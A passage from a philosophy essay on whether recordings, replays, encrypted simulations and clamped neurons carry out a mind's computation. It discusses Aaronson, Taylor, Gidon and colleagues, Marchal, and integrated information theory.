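*Computational Dynamical Systems* (2024) formalises this case by showing that a trivial Turing machine can "simulate" a universal one if the decoder that interprets its tape can be arbitrarily complex. The tape holds the original input and a row of 1s, much like the scan and the stopwatch, and the decoder performs the universal machine's computation. The remedy is to limit the complexity of the encoder and decoder.

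The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the corresponding argument about minds in 2011. Philosophers had claimed that a waterfall could count as playing chess, because someone could label its initial states as chess positions and its final states as good moves. Aaronson replies that to choose a move using the waterfall, someone would need an efficient way to turn a position into an initial state of the water and to read a move from the final state. He thinks any such procedure would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself. More precisely, he conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't, and that needs similar amounts of time and memory.

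Complexity theorists had met the same difficulty. To show that one problem is at least as hard as another, they translate the second into the first. If both problems can be solved in a reasonable (polynomial) time and the translator may also take that long, it can solve the second problem without using the first, so the comparison is meaningless. They therefore use translators too weak to solve either problem, such as ones with very little working memory. Aaronson recommends the same rule for claims about waterfalls.

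One objection is that the test is about usefulness to an observer, and a mind doesn't have to be useful to anyone. A woman with a headache has it whether or not her neighbours could use her brain to predict it. This seems right, and Moravec relies on the same thought when he says that simulated people need no audience. But Aaronson's test can be restated without a user, because the chess player serves only to show which system performs the steps of the calculation. If the translator performs all of them and the waterfall performs none, a computationalist should look for the mind in the translator.

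Another objection is that Aaronson's test, like Chalmers's, depends on what would have happened in other cases. A chess program has to find good moves from many positions, but a single game can be reproduced from a list of its moves, which takes up about a kilobyte and leaves the translator very little to do. Critics add that what the waterfall would have done from other starting states is not part of what the water is doing now. Maudlin raised the same difficulty, and Aaronson's test doesn't remove it.

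The test also does little to rule out playback. A reader can go straight to any frame of a complete recording, which takes much less work than calculating that frame, because the original run has already done the calculation. So the recording saves the reader work as well as supplying the information.

### Computing on encrypted data

The woman's later states are easy to specify from the scan and the stopwatch but take a lot of computation to work out, and nothing is running her mind. Encryption makes the opposite case possible, in which a computer runs the mind but nobody outside can feasibly find it.

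Homomorphic encryption lets us compute on data without decrypting them. A toy version uses a secret odd number as its key, say 1001. To encrypt a bit, we add a small random even number to it and then a random multiple of the key. We might encrypt a 1 as $1 + 6 + 5 \times 1001 = 5012$, and another 1 as $1 + 4 + 8 \times 1001 = 8013$. To decrypt, we divide by the key and check whether the remainder is odd or even.

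A computer that doesn't know the key can still multiply the two encrypted numbers:

$$5012 \times 8013 = 40{,}161{,}156.$$

Dividing the product by 1001 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the product is an encrypted 1. This is correct, because $1 \times 1 = 1$. If the computer adds the numbers instead, it gets 13,025, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is even, so the sum is an encrypted 0, which is correct because the two bits are the same. These two operations, together with an encrypted 1, are enough to build any computation.

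The toy version is easy to break, and the remainders grow with every step until they exceed the key and decryption fails. Craig Gentry discovered the first scheme that can carry out arbitrary computations on encrypted data. Aaronson explains in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* that someone with the key could use such a scheme to prove theorems or simulate planets, while to everyone else the computer would seem to be turning random strings into other random strings. He credits his former student Andy Drucker with asking what would happen if the computer were simulating your brain and the only copy of the key were in another galaxy.

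This computer meets most of the conditions that rocks and recordings fail. Each cell of the simulated grid has its own encrypted number, stored in its own place in memory. The computer works out each encrypted frame from the one before. If one of the numbers had stood for "on" instead of "off", the change would have spread through later frames as the rule requires. One fixed mapping (divide by the key and look at the remainder) covers every cell and step, so it is short and takes little computation. All this is true wherever the key is, and even if the key no longer exists.

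Without the key, finding the mind could take far longer than the age of the universe. A real scheme with a 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible keys, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than $10^{51}$ years to try them all. (A quantum computer could search in about $10^{38}$ steps, which is still hopeless.) But the search program itself would be short, because it only has to try each key until the decrypted grid shows something orderly. A wrong key will almost certainly give noise, since there are far too few keys for one of them to turn petabits of data into a mind by accident. So if only the program's length counts, encryption barely hides the mind. If Almond wants a self-encrypting mind to go on losing measure, he has to count the time the search takes as well as the length of the program.

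A reader can therefore fail to find a mind for two quite different reasons.

| Case | Would the same data fit many different minds? | Could a reader feasibly find the mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock without its book | yes | no |
| Short recording with missing table entries | yes | only the recorded states |
| Scan and stopwatch | no | yes, by running the simulation |
| Complete recording | no | yes, directly |
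| Encrypted simulation, key destroyed | no | no |

Information is absent when the same data would fit many different answers. If only one answer fits but finding it takes too long, the information is present but infeasible to extract. Encryption can produce either situation. Suppose somebody hides a recording by combining each bit with its own random bit, then destroys the list of random bits. Every possible recording of that length now fits the data equally well, one for each possible list. A reader who "decrypted" it would be making up the content, as with Moravec's clock.

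### Taylor's trilemma

In October 2025, Jessica Taylor used encrypted minds to argue that there may be more to reality than physics. Taylor assumes that a digital computer can be conscious, and that a form of homomorphic encryption exists which even quantum computers cannot feasibly break. (Researchers generally expect this, but Taylor notes that it would take a proof that P differs from NP, the best-known open problem in complexity theory, to be certain.)

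In the first case, a company employs simulated people, encrypts them while they work, and decrypts the results with a key it keeps nearby. The workers might even write papers about consciousness. Taylor finds it hard to believe that nobody experienced anything during the work, since the encryption is only one more layer of software. If the key were then moved away a centimetre at a time until it was a light year off, it would be odd for the workers to lose consciousness at some particular centimetre. If destroying the key then ended their experience, an event a light year away would have changed what happened in their minds without physically changing the computer. And if somebody later guessed the key, the workers' consciousness would presumably have to come back.

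If an encrypted mind with no key can be conscious, it knows things about its own experience that an observer who knew the complete physical state of the universe could not feasibly work out. Taylor sees three ways to respond. The first is that even complete knowledge of reality, whatever reality includes, would not let anyone efficiently work out what minds exist and what they experience. The second is that the universe has an underlying substrate that can compute more powerfully than physics allows, as it might if our universe were a simulation. The third is that reality contains additional facts, perhaps about high-level patterns, from which the experience follows easily. Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive and tentatively accepts that one of the other two is true. Either would mean that strict physicalism is false.

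Several commenters saw no problem with the first option. A physical state can determine a fact even if the fact is hard to work out from it. One commenter asked why something that knows a brain's physical state should be able to compute the brain's contents efficiently. Another compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. An observer who knew everything about the air and the light might still be unable to calculate efficiently how the rainbow looks to someone, but nobody infers that its appearance goes beyond physics.

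Taylor replied that there is no clear reason to think rainbows are hard in this sense, and that encryption only makes a general problem easier to see. If an experience results from a difficult computation, that computation ought to be happening somewhere. But for a computationalist, it is happening in the machine that multiplies and adds the encrypted numbers. The difficult computation that nobody performs is the search for the key, which only an outsider needs to do. So the rainbow reply seems stronger than Taylor allows.

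Another commenter objected that if minds can run under encryption, any string of bits contains every possible mind under some key. This is the same problem as the clock, and the length test answers it. A key that turned an arbitrary string into a mind would have to be about as long as the mind, whereas the key to a real encrypted simulation is very short. Someone else suggested that an observer could enter the same encryption and study the mind from inside. The observer might then learn what the mind was experiencing, but could not report it to anyone outside. Taylor later wrote, in a comment on *celene's thoughts on consciousness*, that encrypted consciousness is not paradoxical.

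Aaronson tentatively explores a condition that would avoid the puzzle, namely that a conscious system must constantly and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into lasting records. He distinguishes such systems from those with a clean digital description that an outsider could copy and use to predict them. The condition would presumably exclude the encrypted simulation, but it would exclude the unencrypted one for the same reason.

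### Restarting a mind that nobody can read

If "could be reconstructed" in premise (1) means that someone could feasibly recover the person in readable form, the encrypted simulation is a counterexample. It carries out her mental computation, but nobody without the key could find her in it. A defender can correctly reply that the information is there in principle. But a complete recording also contains the information, both in principle and in practice, so this reply does not help exclude playback.

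Reconstruction, as the argument defines it, may not require decryption. A builder without the key could copy the encrypted numbers to a second computer, along with the public data the scheme needs for its calculations, and let the calculations continue there. The woman would then go on as she would have on the first computer. The builder could not talk to her, or tell whether the numbers represented a woman or something else, such as a weather forecast.

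Suppose somebody saves every encrypted frame and plays them back. Without the key, nobody could say what the original run or the playback was about. But anyone could still tell the two apart by changing one encrypted number and seeing whether the change spread.

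## A recording played back into the same neurons

In the earlier cases, the recording was played by projectors, disks and computers, none of which had ever been part of the person recorded. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, imagine playing a recording back into the brain it came from. A woman sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while researchers record every spike (the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals) from every neuron in her brain. They then make each neuron fire again at the recorded moments. The same living cells go through the same activity twice, so nobody can object that the playback uses the wrong material.

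Researchers can play a recording back into a neuron with a voltage clamp. An electrode measures the neuron's voltage, and an amplifier injects whatever current will bring that voltage to a chosen value. Laboratories routinely clamp single neurons. In one experiment on squid, researchers replayed a recorded spike on the sending side of a synapse, and the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it had to the natural spike. Doing this for a whole brain would be much harder. In 2022 the largest recording array had 65,536 channels, or about one for every 1.3 million neurons in a human brain.

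### From a replay to scattered neurons

The thought experiment starts from the hypothesis that spikes cause consciousness. The woman's brain is then changed step by step, and the question after each change is whether she still sees green.

The replay itself removes the neurons' influence on one another. If one neuron originally made another fire, the amplifiers now make both fire, at the same moments as before. The woman presses the button, but only because the recording includes the neurons that move her finger, so her report is no evidence that she sees anything.

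Next, the researchers stop signals from crossing the synapses by shining light on her brain, which closes receptors they have added to her neurons. No spike changes, because the amplifiers already fix the timing of every one. Finally, surgeons remove her visual cortex and carry it away, and it keeps firing on schedule. If they repeat the operation often enough, they are left with single neurons in different places and no anatomy.

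If the woman stops seeing green as soon as the replay begins, two brains can have the same spikes and differ in consciousness, so the hypothesis is false. If she still sees green after every step, neurons scattered across the world can share an experience. Gidon and colleagues argue that several theories in neuroscience give no reason to think the experience ends at any step between the start of the replay and the scattering of the neurons. According to global workspace theory, for example, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and a replay can reproduce the pattern of the broadcast. If consciousness instead depends on the brain's electromagnetic field, as other theories hold, the experience could end when the surgeons move the tissue, because that changes the field.

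In an informal Twitter poll, Anna Schapiro asked about a similar story in which you wave to yourself in a mirror for thirty seconds. The blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain* reports that 70% of respondents thought you would still see yourself waving during the replay, but only 28% thought so with the synapses blocked. This fell to 24% with the neurons in different laboratories, and to 11% when a time-zone mix-up put the spikes in the wrong order. Blocking the synapses produced by far the largest drop, although it changes no spikes.

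According to the post, you could never remember the half-minute afterwards if no signals crossed your synapses, because synapses store memories by changing in strength. The writer doubts that something which can't change us is an experience. This seems too strict, since a sedated patient can wince during an operation and remember nothing of it later.

Gidon and colleagues also compare the brain with other organs. If researchers replayed the recorded activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would pump blood, and a stomach treated the same way would digest food. They ask why a brain should be different. One possible answer is that heart cells pump blood whatever makes them contract, while some other activities depend on what prompts each part. For example, if electrodes forced two people to repeat yesterday's conversation word for word, neither would be answering the other. The comparison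 with the heart doesn't show which kind of activity experience is.

Whether a replay preserves experience would matter for animal experiments and for patients with brain implants. If it does, replaying the neural activity recorded from an animal in agony would hurt the animal; otherwise, the animal would show every sign of pain but feel nothing. Some blind patients see when electrodes stimulate their visual cortex. If consciousness requires neurons to affect one another, an implant that controlled more and more neurons might eventually make those patients see less.

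### Five simulated neurons

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated the replay on a computer. Their artificial subject has five identical neurons, *a* to *e*, arranged in a ring, and two input nodes that stand for the relay between the eyes and the visual cortex. Each neuron receives signals from the three before it in the ring, so *d* receives them from *a*, *b* and *c*. One input node connects to *a* and the other to *b*. Each spike halves the strength of the synapses it crosses, which then recover over a second or so. This stops the ring from exciting itself indefinitely.

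| Light | Active input nodes | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|
| green | both | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* |
| red | one | *b* |
| blue | one | *a* |

One neuron's signals are too weak to make the others fire, but *a* and *b* together set off the whole ring. Gidon and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this computation gives the subject an experience of green. They invite readers who doubt this of five neurons to substitute any computation that seems sufficient for consciousness.

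They recorded every neuron's voltage under green light and considered two ways of replaying the recording. A feedforward replay overwrites each neuron's voltage with the recorded value, regardless of the signals reaching the neuron. A feedback replay uses a simulated voltage clamp, which compares each neuron's voltage with the recorded value and injects current only when they differ, to correct the difference. Both reproduce the recorded activity.

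In the dark, the feedback clamp made all five neurons fire as they had under green light. It injected into *b* the same current the input node had supplied during the recording. Under red light, *b* received its usual signal from the input node, and the clamp supplied only what was missing at *a*. Neurons *c*, *d* and *e* needed no correction in either case, because *a* and *b* were firing as they had in the recording and the synapses passed their signals on.

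This suggests a better reason than memory for treating the blocking of the synapses as a turning point. The 2022 thought experiment assumes that the replay overrides everything the synapses do, so blocking them removes nothing more. But a voltage clamp works by feedback. In the dark, it has to drive two of the five model neurons. With the synapses blocked, it would have to drive all five. The spikes would be the same, but no neuron would make another fire. So someone who thinks causes matter can consistently say that the woman may still see green during a feedback replay but stops seeing it when the researchers block her synapses.

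### A clamp with nothing to correct

Gidon and colleagues then replayed the green recording while showing the subject a green light. The neurons reached the recorded voltages by themselves, so the clamp injected no current. Each neuron affected the others as it would have without the clamp. But while the clamp was on, the subject would have responded to red or blue light exactly as it did to green. They call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes every alternative response without altering the actual one.

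We can see how this works by clamping the three-state pointer machine to a recording of the short run, in which the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0 take it from A to B, C, B and then C.

| Inputs | States without the clamp | States with the clamp | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | B, C, B, C | B, C, B, C | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | B, A, A, B | B, C, B, C | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | A, A, B, A | B, C, B, C | 4 |

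The clamp corrects the machine once for every input that differs from the recording, so it intervenes in all but one of the sixteen possible series. A feedforward replay would overwrite the state four times in every row, even where the state was already right.

According to computationalism, if experience depends on what the system would have done with other inputs, switching on the amplifier changes or ends the subject's experience of green. But it doesn't change the neurons' activity or their effects on one another. Gidon and colleagues call this paradoxical and think it challenges the view that consciousness arises from computation, in machines or in brains. They suggest that the alternatives that matter may instead be built into the brain's physical make-up, so that nobody could remove them without changing the brain's structure or activity.

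Maudlin's Olympia raises the same conflict with the supervenience thesis in reverse, since the idle copies of Klara add possible responses and the idle clamp removes them. The clamp is also a version of Yudkowsky's machine whose record would overrule the computation, the counterpart of machine Q. But our intuitions about Olympia and the clamp differ. Olympia's armature is so simple that most people want to deny that it has a toothache, with or without the copies. With the clamp, a network of neurons is responding to a light in the ordinary way, and it's natural to think that turning on the amplifier doesn't change what the subject experiences.

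The model's small size doesn't affect this argument, but it does mean that the simulation gives no evidence about consciousness. The main result was predictable without a simulation, because any clamp stops injecting current when the voltage is already right. The simulation does make the case concrete, and it shows how little a feedback clamp has to do even when the stimulus is wrong.

The model also leaves out the noise in living neurons. Its run repeats exactly if the input nodes send the same spikes again, but if the woman looked at the green light a second time, her neurons would never go through exactly the same voltages. A clamp on her brain would constantly have to cancel the new noise and put back the old, so it would never be entirely idle. Gidon and colleagues think it could do this for the electrical effects of noise, though not for the molecular noise itself. The noise is little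 help to a computationalist who thinks that a simulated woman could see green, because her simulation could repeat exactly.

### Rebuilding the woman from the player

Premise (1) of the reconstruction argument covers both the recording and its player, but premise (2) covers only the recording. This difference didn't matter when the player was a projector, but here the player is the woman's own brain. A few seconds of spikes would not reveal her wiring, so premise (2) is true of the recording. But a builder could copy the wiring from the brain playing the recording. So even if both premises are true, they no longer support the conclusion that the replay lacks her computation.

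Suppose that the light in front of her is green and the recording is of green.

| Arrangement | What makes her neurons fire | Her brain's response if the light had been red | Could a builder rebuild her from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp off | her eyes and other neurons | the normal response to red | yes |
| Feedback replay | her eyes and other neurons | the same as to green | yes |
| Feedforward replay | the recording | the same as to green | yes |
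| Replay with blocked synapses | the recording | the same as to green | yes |
| Replay into scattered neurons | the recording | the same as to green | only with a map of the connections |

During a feedforward replay, the structure that would carry out her mental computation is still there, with every synapse in place, but the replay prevents any neuron's firing from depending on another neuron. The structure also survives when the researchers block the synapses, because the receptors open again when they switch off the light. Only the surgeons destroy it, long after the neurons have stopped affecting one another. So if the test of a mind is whether a builder could rebuild her, she loses her mind at a point where nothing changes in how her neurons fire or what makes them fire.

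Olympia's jammed copies also contained a program that they could not run. But the planned run didn't need those copies, so one could dismiss them as spare parts. The synapses in the woman's brain, by contrast, produced her activity when she first saw the light. If a replay can stop them from working and leave her just as easy to rebuild, then a builder who succeeds in rebuilding her shows that she has the right connections, but not that they are doing anything.

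### Marchal's film of a failing network

Bruno Marchal published a precursor of these cases in French in 1988, known in English as the movie graph argument. In Standish's account, the network that supports a conscious experience is in a glass plate, and its artificial neurons exchange flashes of light. A camera films one run. Marchal then cuts some of the links and projects the film onto the plate, so that each neuron still receives its light at the right moment even though the neuron that should have sent it no longer can. He continues until he has cut every link and all the light the neurons receive comes from the film.

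The neurons still go through the same states, so someone who thinks experience depends only on physical activity should accept that the experience continues. But the plate no longer has any effect on what happens, so Marchal removes it. The projector's light then has nothing to act on, so he switches it off. This leaves a strip of film moving through a machine. Motion is relative, so a film moving past a still observer is equivalent to an observer moving past a still film. The film would then be conscious only if somebody was moving past it, which is absurd.

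The later steps are weaker than the earlier ones. In a mailing-list thread with Bruno Marchal in May 2015, Bruce Kellett objected that the projector and film are physical devices too, and that they perform the physical function the cut links used to perform. On this view, replacing the links keeps a physical basis for the experience, but removing the plate does not. Even if the neurons in the plate no longer affected one another, they were still changing state, and those changes were the activity that was supposed to support the experience. Someone who accepts the supervenience thesis can therefore reject the removal of the plate, and need not conclude that the film alone supports the experience. That still leaves the problem from the 2022 thought experiment of whether neurons can support an experience when something else makes all of them fire.

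Standish's own worry is that somebody had to run the network to film it, and the replay neither adds to that experience nor takes anything away. He explains that Marchal therefore limits the disputed thesis to a particular time and place. On this version, the replay may match the original physically, but the experience belongs only to the original computation. This is plausible for a film on a shelf, but harder to believe of a woman who is looking at a green light with an idle clamp attached to her neurons, because if she sees green now, her experience can't belong only to the day of the recording.

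Standish draws a much larger conclusion from the argument. He thinks that if computationalism is true and reality is large enough to run every program, the physics we observe must follow from facts about computation, and underlying matter explains nothing. Someone can accept Kellett's objection without accepting this conclusion.

Marchal's argument partly inspired Muhlestein's case of Woody, the simulated man whose grid of lamps runs while a film of its earlier run is projected onto it. In *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, Muhlestein also suggests variations between a film that has no effect and one that supplies all the light. The experimenters could project the film onto only a few cells, or disconnect the lamps in some cells and let the film shine in their place. They could switch some cells off, and the neighbours would still receive the right light. They could also switch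 off every cell that stays dark throughout the run, which would not change the light.

In another version, the cells have shutters instead of lamps. A cell signals "on" by opening its shutter to let in light from outside. Normally the light falls on every cell, but the experimenters could light only the cells that were on in the recording. The only difference is that some closed shutters are now in the dark. The light passing through the open shutters is the same as before, which avoids the objection that the film gives each bright signal two sources.

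Each arrangement removes different responses. Under the film, a cell can't signal "off" where the film is bright, but it can still light up where the film is dark. With the shutters, a cell can close where the recording has light, but it can't signal "on" where the recording has none. The voltage clamp prevents both kinds of departure from the recording. If losing responses reduced an experience, we would have to ask how much of Woody's experience of the rose each arrangement removes, even though none of them changes which cells signal during the run itself.

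### Whether an idle clamp makes a difference

One reply to the paradox is that the clamp does make a physical difference. The amplifier is on, measuring every neuron at every moment and comparing the result with the recording. If a neuron departed from the recording, the amplifier would inject current at once. This is a more substantial difference than a piece of metal hanging between two gears that never move. But all the extra activity is in the amplifier. An ideal clamp affects the neurons only by injecting current, and here it injects none. So this reply works only if an experience can depend on events outside the neurons that have no effect on them.

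Integrated information theory implies something close to this. Giulio Tononi and colleagues start from axioms about experience and derive a measure of consciousness, $\Phi$, from the ways in which a system's parts could affect one another. Calculating $\Phi$ requires the probability that each possible state of the system would lead to each other state, including states that never occur, so even inactive neurons count. Gidon and colleagues point out that, according to the theory, a brain could have a high $\Phi$ while all its neurons were silent, provided they could still affect one another.

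The pointer machine shows why a clamp lowers such a measure. If the machine starts in one of its three states at random and receives a random input, its next state carries about 0.58 bits of information about the previous one. With the clamp on, it carries none, because the recording alone determines the next state. ($\Phi$ is more complicated, but it depends on the same kind of probabilities.) So in the 2022 thought experiment, the theory implies that the woman loses consciousness as soon as the replay begins. In the 2025 simulation, it implies that $\Phi$ falls sharply even when the clamp has nothing to correct. Gidon and colleagues find this as counterintuitive as the computationalist's answer, but they don't regard it as a formal problem for the theory, which ties consciousness to what a system is rather than what it does.

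This is consistent, but it has an unwelcome consequence for anyone who accepts multiple realisability. Campero and colleagues explain that, according to the theory, an ordinary computer has a low $\Phi$ whatever program it runs, because a few serial components carry out every step. The theory would therefore exclude the original simulation of a brain along with the playback. A table of whole states is also not enough to determine $\Phi$. In one example, three networks of three units each go through the same eight states in the same way but differ in their wiring and their $\Phi$.

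Kanai and Ma dispute the theory's conclusion about computers, arguing that treating hardware components as the units is a choice made from outside the system, and that a combination of components might better capture the system's own organisation. According to the theory, a system is conscious only at the one scale where $\Phi$ is greatest. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a system could be conscious at several scales. If it could, a simulated brain might have experiences whatever the theory implies about the chips.

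A computationalist can also deny that the idle clamp changes the computation. A vase in thick packing is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped. Similarly, the woman's neurons are still disposed to respond differently to red light, even though the clamp would prevent them from doing so. Their response to green light depends on the dispositions they have always had. This reply fits well with Klein's definition of implementation, which is based only on the dispositions of the material that does the computing. It also fits the suggestion by Gidon and colleagues that the alternatives built into the brain are the ones that matter, because the clamp leaves those alternatives in place.

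Harry Frankfurt used a similar thought experiment in 1969 to argue about moral responsibility. Jones intends to do something wrong, and someone has secretly put a device in his brain that would make him do it if he changed his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device stays idle. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible even though he could not have avoided the act. Gidon and colleagues imagine replacing the device with a counterfactual eraser and ask whether a functionalist could still hold Jones responsible, since he may have lost consciousness. Anyone who treats the clamp like the packing around a vase can answer that Jones was conscious and acted on his own decision.

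They anticipate the reply that the clamp is outside the computation. They describe a Turing machine with a device that checks each step and overrules any that departs from the recording. They argue that the device, though it looks external, is part of the machine's transition function, because testing other inputs would show that some states have become unreachable. Those states are unreachable for the machine and the device taken together, but that doesn't show that we have to take them together, any more than the packing around the vase shows that the vase has become tough.

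Kanai and Ma's account seems to imply two answers. They describe a system partly by how it would respond if somebody altered one of its components, and the clamp would undo any alteration before it could spread. By that standard, the brain and clamp together no longer have the right organisation. But they also don't count components that are idle on the actual run. If an idle part can't add responses to a computation, it is hard to see why it could remove them. If we leave out the clamp for this reason, the woman's brain carries out the same computation whether the amplifier is on or off.

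This reply doesn't work for the feedforward replay, in which the recording makes every neuron fire and the neurons' dispositions to respond to one another play no part. A computationalist can deny that the woman sees green in that case, but must then allow that two brains with identical spikes can differ in consciousness. Someone who thinks a computation consists of parts affecting one another should accept that consequence anyway.

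The 2025 paper ends with a warning against treating machines as conscious when they are not. The clamp doesn't support this warning by itself, because it works the same way on living neurons as on simulated ones. Campero and colleagues, who include Aru, classify the general problem about counterfactuals as an objection to computationalism that leaves open whether digital systems can be conscious. The clamp seems to be the same kind of objection.

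The hardest part of the computationalist's reply is deciding what belongs to the brain and what belongs to its surroundings. Gidon and colleagues point out that green glasses, which turn all light green, would also stop the subject from responding to red, as would replaying the recording into the two input nodes. They say that neither changes the computation behind the experience of green, whereas a replay into the cortex does. But imposing the recording on *a* and *b* alone would fix the firing of *c*, *d* and *e* just as completely, and a real visual system has many more stages between the eye and the cortex. Under a green light, a clamp at any of these stages injects no current. It would be strange if moving it one stage further in ended the woman's experience of green.
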